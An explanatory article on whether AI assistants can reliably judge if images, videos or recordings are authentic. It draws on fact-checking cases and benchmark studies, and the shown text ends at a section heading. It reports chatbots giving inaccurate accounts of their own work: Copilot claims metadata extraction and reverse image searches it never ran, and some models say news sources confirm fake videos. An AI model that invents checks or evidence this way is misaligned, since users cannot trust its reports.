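# Should AI assistants say whether a photo, video or recording is authentic?

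## What does it mean to ask whether a picture or recording is authentic?

A person who sees a photograph of a bombed street online can upload it to an AI assistant and ask, "is this real?" AI assistants are chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Most now accept pictures as well as text, and some also take video and sound. On the social network X, users can instead tag Grok under a post and get a public reply. People make more of these requests during wars. On 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an analysis by Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ. Many of those users wanted Grok to check claims about the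 conflict.

An authenticity verdict is a reply that calls a picture or recording real, fake, AI-made, altered or from another event. Whether the verdict is right depends on what the user meant by "is this real?" The user may be asking whether AI made the file, whether someone altered it, or whether it shows the event that the poster says it shows. Google DeepMind's Backstory, an experimental tool for investigating online images, covers much the same questions by looking for signs of AI generation, for digital alteration and for earlier uses of the image on the web. Sud and Bregler (2025) warned in *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory* that knowing whether AI made an image usually does not settle whether the image is trustworthy.

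### How the answers come apart

In March 2026 a picture of people leaning over body bags spread online as a photograph of Iranian parents burying their children after a missile strike on a school. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. The strike reportedly happened. Iranian authorities gave a death toll of 168, and satellite images show burn marks around a school in the city of Minab. But the picture was fabricated. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in digital media forensics at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that several of the shrouds carried identical portraits and that other faces were featureless smears. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find described it as an AI-generated photo, shared "symbolically".

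On 29 April 2026, John Swinney, Scotland's First Minister, posted a photograph of himself with supporters of the Scottish National Party (SNP) under a digital billboard. Some of the placards are garbled, faces are blurred and a few bodies run into each other, and at least two dozen users asked whether it was AI. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* compares it with news agency photographs of the same press call, which show a very similar scene with a darker billboard and legible placards. The party said it had edited the picture in a hurry because sunlight obscured the billboard, and insisted that the people were real. The gathering took place as described, but the picture was altered, and whether AI was used is still unknown because the party did not answer Full Fact's question about it.

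The footage of the Glasgow fire was real, but its caption was false. On 8 March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and an account on X posted footage of it as firefighting in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Full Fact matched the clip to a video from the publisher Vyro Media that the BBC had also used (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026). A perfect test for AI generation would have correctly found that the footage was not AI-generated, but a user who saw that result could still have believed that it showed Tel Aviv.

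Cases like Glasgow are common. In the first days of the Iran war, Full Fact identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images (*AI images, old videos and false viral claims*, 2026). One of the videos showed a 2015 warehouse explosion in China and had already been shared as footage of Ukraine in 2022 and of Tel Aviv in 2024. According to *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked by October 2026, so a search for AI would not catch the rest.

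An item can also fail on more than one count. Malashenko (2026), in *Image Of Crowds Does NOT Show 'Unite The Kingdom' Rally In London*, reported for the fact-checking site Lead Stories that a picture of a vast crowd, which X users presented as a London rally of 16 May 2026, had been online since at least February and that AI detection tools flagged it as edited or generated. A video's sound and pictures can come from different sources. In October 2026, a video circulated as footage from a Flydubai flight on which a passenger had reportedly stabbed a pilot. Full Fact's *Video of Flydubai plane isn't from Israel flight attack incident* (2026) established that it joined pictures of a different flight to audio from a 2022 turbulence video, an edit that didn't require AI.

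Lawyers and fact-checkers both judge authenticity in relation to a claim about the item. Under *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* (2011), part of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an exhibit must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it "is what the proponent claims it is". On this view, a photograph is authentic only as a photograph of something in particular. Fact-checkers use labels from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for tagging web pages, and apply them to an item in the context in which someone shared it. The label *DecontextualizedContent* covers unaltered pictures, video or audio presented with, for example, a false date or place, and it can also apply to media rated "original". The full list, *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, has further labels for edited, transformed, staged and satirical material, but none for "made by AI".

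The questions about AI and alteration do not have simple yes-or-no answers either. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, separates many cases in its vocabulary *Digital Source Type*, including a plain camera capture, a phone picture that software merges automatically from several frames, a photograph retouched by a person with ordinary tools, one retouched with generative AI, and an image created outright by generative AI. Ordinary phone photography can therefore involve AI without deception. Labels that merge these cases cause problems. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had marked five images from politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it; Google then updated the tool. Even when such a label is correct, users cannot tell from it whether the pictured scene ever existed.

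### Five kinds of evidence

An assistant can draw on five kinds of evidence, and they bear on different questions.

The most readily available evidence is the assistant's own reading of the image. Today's assistants are built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. They can notice the same things a careful person would, such as garbled lettering, odd hands, inconsistent shadows or a recognisable statue. Developers differ in how much they promise about this ability. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Vision*, warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and should not be relied on for that. Visual clues are also ambiguous. Smeared faces helped Lyu identify the funeral image as synthetic, but the SNP picture also had blurred faces and garbled placards, even though the camera had photographed real people.

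An AI-image detector is a separate program trained to score how likely an image is to be AI-made. An assistant has to call it as a tool.

A watermark is a signal that the generating tool places in the picture, video or sound itself, for a matching detector to read. The best known is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and other companies have since adopted. A detector works only on output from tools that add its watermark. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, listed four companies whose images Google's public SynthID site could recognise: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

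Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and editing history, attached to the file and cryptographically signed by a company. The open standard for these records is C2PA, and they are known publicly as Content Credentials. An assistant can use them only if it receives them, and Anthropic says Claude receives no metadata from the images users give it.

The last kind of evidence lies outside the file, in earlier copies and reports. Checkers can use reverse image search to look for the same or similar pictures elsewhere on the web, and can also search news coverage, agency photographs and existing fact-checks. AI agents can now do much of this work unattended. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) described leaving an agent to check 82 photographs from X overnight. The software could not read SynthID marks, so it had to look for other evidence, and many of its checks led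 to older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, judged the results far better than almost any person could manage.

| Evidence | Did AI make it? | Did someone alter it? | Does it show the claimed event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own reading | Suggestive clues | Suggestive clues | Landmarks, signs and uniforms can support or contradict a caption |
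| AI-image detector | A likelihood score | Sometimes, if the edit used AI | No |
| Watermark | Yes, if a participating tool made the file and the mark survives | Yes, if a participating tool made the edit and the mark survives | No |
| Signed metadata | Yes, if the record names an AI tool | Yes, for the edits on record | Indirectly, for example through a capture date |
| Search for earlier copies and reports | Sometimes, through the creator's own account or a fact-check | Yes, if another version turns up | Yes; usually the strongest evidence |

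Most of this evidence proves more when it is found than when it is missing. A copy from February proves that a picture does not show a rally in May, but a search that finds no earlier copy proves very little, since the picture may be new or the search may have missed one. Similarly, a missing SynthID watermark does not show that a picture is free of AI, as Full Fact reminded its readers during the Iran war.

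A chatbot's reply can leave unclear which evidence it rests on. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) explains that Gemini will check for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning". Those two sources deserve very different amounts of trust, but the user receives them combined in one paragraph. The feature also invites questions it cannot settle. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests asking "Is this a real video?", but the verification tool checks only for SynthID and Content Credentials. Neither check would be likely to reveal that the caption on the Glasgow clip is false.

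### False dismissal and false endorsement

An assistant's verdict can be a false dismissal, which means telling the user that genuine media is AI-made, altered or from another event, or a false endorsement, which means vouching for media that is fabricated, miscaptioned or altered in a way that changes its meaning.

Grok made both a false endorsement and a false dismissal about the Glasgow fire. When a user asked about the video with the Tel Aviv caption, Grok said it showed firefighters at a blaze in Tel Aviv. Another user asked whether a photograph from the scene in Glasgow was real, and Grok repeatedly insisted that AI had generated it. Full Fact traced that photograph to a street near the station and matched its details to other images of the fire.

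AI assistants made the same two errors about the Minab school strike. In a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026, Grok and one Gemini model said the fabricated funeral picture was a real photograph. The Catalan broadcaster 3Cat reported that Grok also wrongly attributed genuine footage of the strike's aftermath to a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul.

Nobody called the Minab footage AI-made, but a mistake about where footage was filmed is the same kind of mistake as wrongly calling it fabricated, because the user wants to know whether the item is evidence of the event. "AI made this" and "this is Kabul in 2021" both tell the user that it is not. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, for example, a genuine video showed lines of fire burning in the drainage canals along a boulevard, and Grok attributed it to a 2017 wildfire in California. When X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer,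 it replied, "Real events yes, this video no," accepting that the strikes had taken place but still rejecting the footage.

People also treat such replies as dismissals. RTÉ reported that in July 2025 Grok identified a girl seeking food in Gaza, photographed by the Associated Press, as a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, and that users then called for the picture to be flagged as misinformation. Two months later London's Metropolitan Police posted video of a clash at a rally on Whitehall, and Grok identified it as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square. Full Fact recounted in *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* (2025) that the force had to publish a labelled comparison to show where its officers had been standing.

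A wrong location may be harder to doubt than a wrong claim that a video was made with AI, because it comes with specific details that look like the result of a search. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow video named an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv, all of them wrong. OpenAI objected that the trial used its developer interface, which differs from the consumer product, and that it supplied links to posts instead of the video files. Those differences may mean the answer was not typical, but they don't make the invented details less convincing to a reader.

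Some verdicts are right about one question and wrong about another. In the same trial, a Gemini model called footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The footage was real but miscaptioned, so a user who believed the reply would have been right to distrust the post but wrong to conclude that the fire was invented. The reply therefore counts as a false dismissal of the footage. The definition of false endorsement specifies alteration *in meaning* because of cases like the SNP picture. An assistant that confirmed the picture as a record of a real press call would not have misled anyone, since brightening a billboard does not change what happened there. But it would have been false to add that the picture was unedited.

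An AI assistant can correctly warn that part of an image is fake while wrongly saying the rest is real. Novak used Google's tools to generate a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's mascot, then asked Gemini about it. Gemini correctly identified Grimace as an addition but said the rest was a real photograph of the two men.

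## How often are assistants' verdicts wrong?

Single cases such as the Grimace picture show that assistants make mistakes, but not how often. Three organisations have tried to find out by asking several chatbots about items that the organisations had checked or were checking themselves. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University did so in August 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard published its test in January 2026, and Full Fact began a longer trial in February 2026.

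The Tow Center's and NewsGuard's results can't be combined into one error rate, because the Tow Center used only genuine photographs and NewsGuard used only fake videos. Neither test shows how well a chatbot can tell real from fake, since one that always answered "fake" would get a perfect score on NewsGuard's test and zero on the Tow Center's. Academic researchers have since published tests that include both real and fake material. In one from October 2026, eight general-purpose AI models wrongly rejected about 6% of genuine press photographs on average and missed about half of the fakes.

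### Genuine photographs

The Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies, all showing news events of a kind that often attracts misinformation. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Researchers asked each one whether the photograph was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, but got all three right only a little more than a quarter of the time.

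Fourteen of the 280 answers (5%) passed. An answer could correctly call a photograph real and still fail because it named the wrong photographer, so the 5% pass rate does not mean that the chatbots misjudged authenticity 95% of the time. In the separate figures for false dismissals, every model called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did this to six of them.

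Ten photographs are too few to establish an error rate. If they were a random sample of press photographs, one error in ten would give a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%, and six errors would give one from about 26% to 88%. A model's verdict could also differ between copies of the same picture. Sometimes it called a downloaded copy AI-generated and a screenshot real, and sometimes the opposite.

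When the chatbots wrongly dismissed a photograph, they often justified it by claiming that no news organisation had published the picture. GPT-5, for example, rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that its search had found no copy at a reputable outlet or photo agency, and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press. This argument is reasonable only if the search is good, and these searches were poor. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words, searched for those words and then refined the search, instead of running a reverse image search.

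This method gave Perplexity its only correct answer on the ten photographs, for an Associated Press picture of the October 2024 floods in Valencia. Perplexity identified a Spanish-looking number plate, southern European buildings and brown floodwater, then found the right event, date and photographer. Grok picked out many of the same details but gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues pointed to Europe.

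The same description can also fit more than one picture. One photograph showed a kitchen in the Moroccan village of Azgour after the September 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high dated it to the first weeks of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine and placed it there. An agency photograph from Kharkiv shows a kitchen damaged by shelling, and "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both rooms.

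Copilot invented the checks it cited when asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have extracted the camera's metadata, run the picture through three reverse image search engines, used a geolocation tool and searched US copyright records. The upload was a screenshot that contained no such metadata. Copilot said all these methods confirmed that a "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Anyone looking at the photograph would probably doubt that answer, but the same invented checks would make a more plausible answer persuasive.

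The chatbots' tone was a poor guide to whether they were right. Some hedged correct answers with words such as "likely", while others were confident and wrong. When the researchers used modes that search and reason for longer, the chatbots declined to answer less often, but their answers were not necessarily more accurate. GPT-5's better score came partly from what appeared to be real reverse image searches, which it ran on only some photographs.

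### Fakes

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reported NewsGuard's test of the opposite error, mistaking AI-generated videos for real ones. NewsGuard used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos illustrating false claims from its database. Sora puts a small moving logo on its videos, so the testers made a second copy of each video with the logo removed. They uploaded both copies to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked of each copy "is this real" and, separately, "is this AI-generated". Each chatbot therefore received 40 prompts about marked videos and 40 about unmarked ones. NewsGuard did not state which models answered, but The Decoder, in *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, presumed they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

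| Chatbot | Failure rate, marks removed | Failure rate, marks visible | Tests in which it disclosed that it cannot detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% | 10% |

The difference between the two failure rates suggests that the chatbots mostly relied on the logo to identify fakes. They sometimes misinterpreted the logo too. Grok mistook the word "Sora" on one video for a broadcaster's name and described the clip as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist. When the logo was missing, some replies added false details. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old child, placed it at the US-Mexico border, and told the testers that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it.

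NewsGuard counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot called the video real, denied that AI had made it or declined to answer. It did not publish separate figures, so readers can't tell how many failures were false endorsements and how many were refusals. A user who hears "I can't tell" is clearly better off than one who hears "this is real". NewsGuard's published method also has no category for a reply that rejects the story without mentioning AI. The 40 prompts covered only 20 videos from one generator, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

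OpenAI did not dispute the basic finding. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but did not explain why ChatGPT so rarely tells users this. People can now upload an image, audio file or PDF to a separate website that checks for OpenAI's own provenance signals. The site can identify some of the company's output, but it does not make ChatGPT's verdicts on unmarked videos more reliable.

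Google replied that it had so far announced verification only for content made with its own AI. NewsGuard had also tested five images from Google's generator Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini recognised all five after the testers removed the visible marks. Google attributes this to Gemini's check for the invisible SynthID watermark.

Without such a check, a chatbot has no special ability to recognise what its own company's models have made. During protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir in October 2025, people shared a picture that appeared to show men marching with flags and torches. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) reports that Gemini and Copilot both identified it as a genuine image of the protest, although the news agency AFP found that Gemini had generated it. The article also reports that AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, called a picture of Elizaldy Co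 authentic. Co is a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, and the picture seemed to place him in Portugal. A web developer had made it "for fun" with Google's own generator, and it drew more than a million views.

In *Beyond Generation* (2026), Gemini 3 recognised 67.8% of its own images of faces as AI-generated. It recognised a higher share of the faces made by four of the six other image generators.

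### Claims that are still spreading

Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims while people were sharing them, whereas the Tow Center used photographs that had been published for some time and NewsGuard used videos that had never circulated. For each claim, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. They put it to the chatbots just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro).

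Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. One entry in its list can cover several models. For example, all three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook footage of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 for footage of the May 2026 march.

Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern a picture or a video. In 16 of them, at least one model treated fabricated, edited or fictional material as real, including a video game clip that ChatGPT identified as Israeli missile defences and a scene from an Egyptian television series. In ten, a model linked real material to the wrong event. In the remaining one, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of the market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Full Fact mostly investigates claims that turn out to be false, so the chatbots in its trial had few chances to reject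 genuine material. The single case therefore does not show that they rarely make this mistake.

Full Fact has not published how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors cannot be turned into an error rate. Grok appears in 20 of the 27 entries about pictures and videos, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven, but these counts would be a reliable way to rank the chatbots only if Full Fact had asked each one the same questions.

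Many answers improved once Full Fact's articles were online. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window corrected itself, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election victory celebration. Grok had called an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances real, and one Gemini model had repeated a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Later correct answers on both claims cited the fact-checks. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, Gemini 3.1 Pro still said AI had made the market fire footage, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok also corrected a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly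 added that he was not the mayor.

A chatbot that corrects itself by finding a fact-check helps people who ask later. But people often ask in the first hours, before anyone has published a fact-check, and a test that uses only old, well-documented fakes would miss the errors they encounter.

Google and OpenAI both objected to the trial. Google said Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that does not represent how most people use AI. It also said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website after Full Fact got in touch, Gemini consistently debunked them. The complaint about old models is fair for Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, the month the trial began, and it made serious errors too. Google's retest is weak evidence about the original answers, because by then Gemini could find Full Fact's articles on the same claims.

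OpenAI's complaint that the chatbots received links instead of files has some merit, because a model that cannot open a link has to guess what the post contains. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale, which would be strange mistakes for a model that had seen the picture. Some of the 39 errors may therefore reveal little about how well these models judge images. They still count against the chatbots as sources of advice, since a chatbot that has not seen a picture should say so.

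### Tests with both real and fake images

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models of the kind that power chatbots on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them from fact-checkers' reports, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The models could not search the web, had little or no time to reason, and had to answer either "real" or "fake" even when the evidence was inconclusive. The table gives the results for four of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers of images in the test.

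| Model | Fakes caught | Real photos called fake | Share of "real" verdicts that were wrong | Share of "fake" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 28% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 29% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 36% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.5% | 16.6% | 30% | 22% |

In this test, a "fake" verdict from Gemini or GPT was far more likely to be right than a "real" one. The figures in the last two columns depend on the share of fakes, which was nearly half here but could be much lower or higher among the pictures people actually submit.

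The low rate of false dismissals may not hold in everyday use. More than half of the genuine photographs came from two broadcasters' websites, whereas users often upload blurry phone pictures or compressed screenshots. The Tow Center also used professional photographs, and the chatbots it tested rejected them more often. This may be partly because those models were older and partly because they could search. GPT-5 rejected the Gaza photograph because it had searched and found nothing, a mistake that a model without a search tool cannot make.

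Yu and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the context around an image. For 126 of the fakes, they compared the models' results on the whole post, including any captions and visible marks, with their results on the picture alone. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% of these fakes when given the whole post but only 34% when given just the picture, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 78% to 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected one picture of a train because it bore a Sora logo, then accepted the same picture without the logo as plausible news footage. These results match NewsGuard's finding, but with newer models and still images.

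Small edits were harder still. The researchers obtained the original photographs for 20 edited pictures. Gemini classified both versions correctly in eight of the 20 pairs, and GPT did so in one. In one pair, someone had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 systems in the study, which included specialised detectors, classified both versions of that photograph correctly.

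Yu and colleagues did not count genuine photographs with false captions as fakes, so their results leave out cases like the Glasgow fire.

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether an image shows what it appears to show. The researchers sorted 1,527 images by whether outside evidence supported or refuted their content. An AI-generated image counted as supported if it depicted a documented situation, so the results do not measure how well models recognise real photographs. The researchers gave several models web search, reverse image search and tools for reading web pages, but blocked fact-checking sites. The models therefore had to investigate for themselves, as a chatbot must when a claim is new.

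With these tools, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the supported images and rejected 72% of the refuted ones. Without them, the figures were 80% and 72%, so searching barely improved its verdicts. Searching did greatly improve its reasons, raising the share of answers with both the right verdict and enough evidence for it from 4% to 50%. Even so, about a third of its correct verdicts still lacked adequate evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 95% of the refuted images but accepted only 30% of the supported ones, even with the tools, so testing it only on refuted images would overstate its accuracy. One weakness of the study is that another model under test, Gemini 3.7 Flash, graded all the answers.

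AI-generated video can be harder to judge than still images. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had nine video generators continue the scenes from the clips' opening frames. Five people then reviewed a selection of the clips, and all five judged 633 of the generated ones to be real. On this group, Gemini's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fakes it caught and the share of real clips it accepted, was about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose these videos because they had fooled people, so the figure describes the hardest cases, not the average fake. But people also have the most reason to ask for a second opinion in these cases.

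Newer models do better on the same images. In Wang and colleagues' tests without tools, balanced accuracy rose from 66% for GPT-5.2 to 76% for GPT-5.5, and from 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 76% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Results from 2025 therefore probably overstate how often current assistants would fail on the same material. But the fakes are improving too. In *Beyond Generation*, Gemini 2.5 recognised about 80% of the faces made by Google models of its own generation, but only 40% of those made by Gemini 3. None of these tests includes OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable, so they do not show how well the latest assistants detect the latest fakes.

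## Why can an AI model not tell by looking?

A forensic analyst can examine every pixel of a file, but a vision-language model often works from a smaller copy because the software first shrinks large pictures. The software then cuts the picture into small squares called patches, and the model's vision encoder turns these into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The language model processes the vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer. Shrinking the picture can erase evidence of AI generation, and the encoder's training does little to make it preserve any evidence that remains.

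### From pixels to vectors

OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a picture of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels. At full size, GPT-5.6 would need 35,344 patches to cover it, more than the limit of 30,000. At the "high" detail setting, the software shrinks the picture until 2,500 patches cover it. These figures imply that each patch is 32 pixels wide and the shrunken picture is about 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, so shrinking removes roughly 93% of the pixels before the model receives the picture. Anthropic describes a similar process for Claude, with patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Claude receives only the first frame of an uploaded animation.

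This matters because image generators leave faint statistical traces. Many, for example, enlarge a small internal version of the picture to full size, which creates regular patterns among neighbouring pixels that people can't see. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels and can wipe out these patterns. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) notes that ordinary compression also easily destroys such traces.

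Developers train vision-language models to connect pictures with words, so the encoder's vectors mainly capture what a picture shows. A photograph of a street and an AI-made copy of it fit the same description, so this training does little to teach a model to tell them apart.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Residual Injection for Full-Spectrum Forensic Signal Perception*, measured how well each layer of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, separates real images from fake ones. They ran 35,000 photographs through the component of an image generator that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. The rebuilt copies showed the same scenes, so only the generator's traces set them apart from the originals. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. For ordinary AI images, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers. For the rebuilt copies, it stayed at about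 81% from the first layer to the last. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so some of the traces survived, but they became no easier to detect in later layers. Even the 81% came from classifiers trained to look for them.

Retraining the whole model on these traces damaged its other abilities. Its score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, fell from 55% to 4%. Lin and colleagues avoided this by adding a separate branch that feeds the traces into the later layers. Their detector did well on most existing tests, but when Yu and colleagues tried it on fakes that had circulated online, it caught 30% of them and wrongly flagged 19% of genuine photographs.

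Even a signal that a company adds on purpose may not help a model that judges only by looking. In *Beyond Generation*, Gemini's accuracy on its own images was about 10% lower with the invisible SynthID watermark than without it.

### Visible oddities

Without the faint traces, a model has to rely mostly on flaws that a careful person could also see. *ThinkFake* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all failed to tell real images from AI-generated ones.

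The best models have since become good at telling some kinds of AI-made picture from real ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, a third of them real photographs and the rest AI-made versions of the same people. It compared the results with those of 1,667 adults who had judged portraits from the same set. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

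| Observer | AI portraits caught | Real portraits called AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1.5% |
| Adults aged 20 to 69 | 85% | 14% |

Some AI models can therefore sometimes tell by looking. But the portraits came from the July 2025 versions of two generators and had been online since August 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. The table also shows that some models are quicker than others to call a picture AI-made. Claude Fable 5 separated real from AI better than any human age group, but it leaned so far towards answering "AI-made" that it gave that answer for almost a quarter of the real people.

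The models' stated confidence now matches their accuracy more closely. Llama 4 Maverick's confidence averaged 87.5%, but it was right 58% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a user could not easily use it to pick out the wrong answers.

The models' explanations were less useful than they sounded. Nearly half mentioned over-smooth skin or surfaces. Answers that cited smoothness had an accuracy 24 points above average on AI portraits but 78 points below average on real photographs. The models mostly described a face as too smooth once they had called it AI, whether or not that verdict was correct. Smoothness still carried some information, because "AI" verdicts that cited it were correct more often than those that did not. None of the explanations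 mentioned uncertainty or a hunch, although about half of the human participants said they had relied on intuition.

Portraits are also easier to judge than documents. Garbled lettering used to give AI images away, but newer generators can write clean text. For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 false notices, receipts, certificates and screenshots, many styled to look scanned or photographed. GPT-5.4 caught 11.5% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% while wrongly flagging 4% of 450 real documents and screenshots. One model reply called a fabricated notice about a postponed exam real because its typography, layout and paper texture were consistent. Human annotators, judging by majority vote, caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real items.

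Fakes have become harder to recognise. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested models on almost 11,000 images that Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, had identified as AI-generated. For genuine examples, it used an equal number of miscaptioned images. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, caught 82% of the AI images from early 2023 but 62% of those from late 2025. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 61% to 46%. The model versions were the same for every period, so the decline must come from the images, although the models may also have seen more of the older ones in training. False alarms stayed roughly level. Over the whole period, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine images and Gemma 31%.

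### Searches, fresh news and leading questions

An assistant with a search tool doesn't have to depend on appearance, but it can search badly. In the Tow Center test, according to CJR, most of the chatbots searched with a description of the picture instead of matching the picture itself. A description leaves out most of the details that make a photograph unique, such as the exact position of each crack in a wall, so the search can easily miss an existing copy.

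A search that finds nothing is especially misleading in the first minutes after an event, when a genuine photo from a witness's phone may have no earlier copies or news coverage. An assistant that treats missing coverage as a sign of fabrication will wrongly dismiss the earliest evidence.

A model can sometimes spot a fake using what it learned in training. Yu and colleagues showed models a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi K3 rejected it partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the lighting and terrain looked right. A model has no such knowledge of events that took place after its training ended, and it may reject a genuine picture of something unexpected because the picture conflicts with what it learned.

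The rest of the prompt can also change a model's verdict on a picture. Kim and colleagues showed each model four labelled example portraits before the test, then repeated the test five times with different examples. On average, about a quarter of a model's answers changed at least once. Claude Fable 5 changed 11% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Terra 37%. Some of this was random variation, since two of the OpenAI models also changed around 10% of their answers when the prompt stayed the same.

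Liang and colleagues asked models about their crisis videos in different ways, requesting a simple verdict, a diagnosis or a rating. Changing the form of the question made some models switch from mostly answering "real" to mostly answering "fake", or the reverse. GPT-5.5's answers hardly changed, but only because it called nearly every clip real. It accepted more than 99% of the genuine clips but caught only 3% to 4% of the generated ones, so its consistency was not evidence of good judgement.

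Users also reveal what they already believe, for example by asking "this is AI, isn't it?" *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies how multimodal models give way to a user's mistaken belief while reasoning about a picture. One sign it looks for is a model changing its description of the visual details to fit the user's view. Someone who asks this about a genuine photograph could then receive a list of flaws that aren't there.

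### How a dedicated detector works, and where it fails

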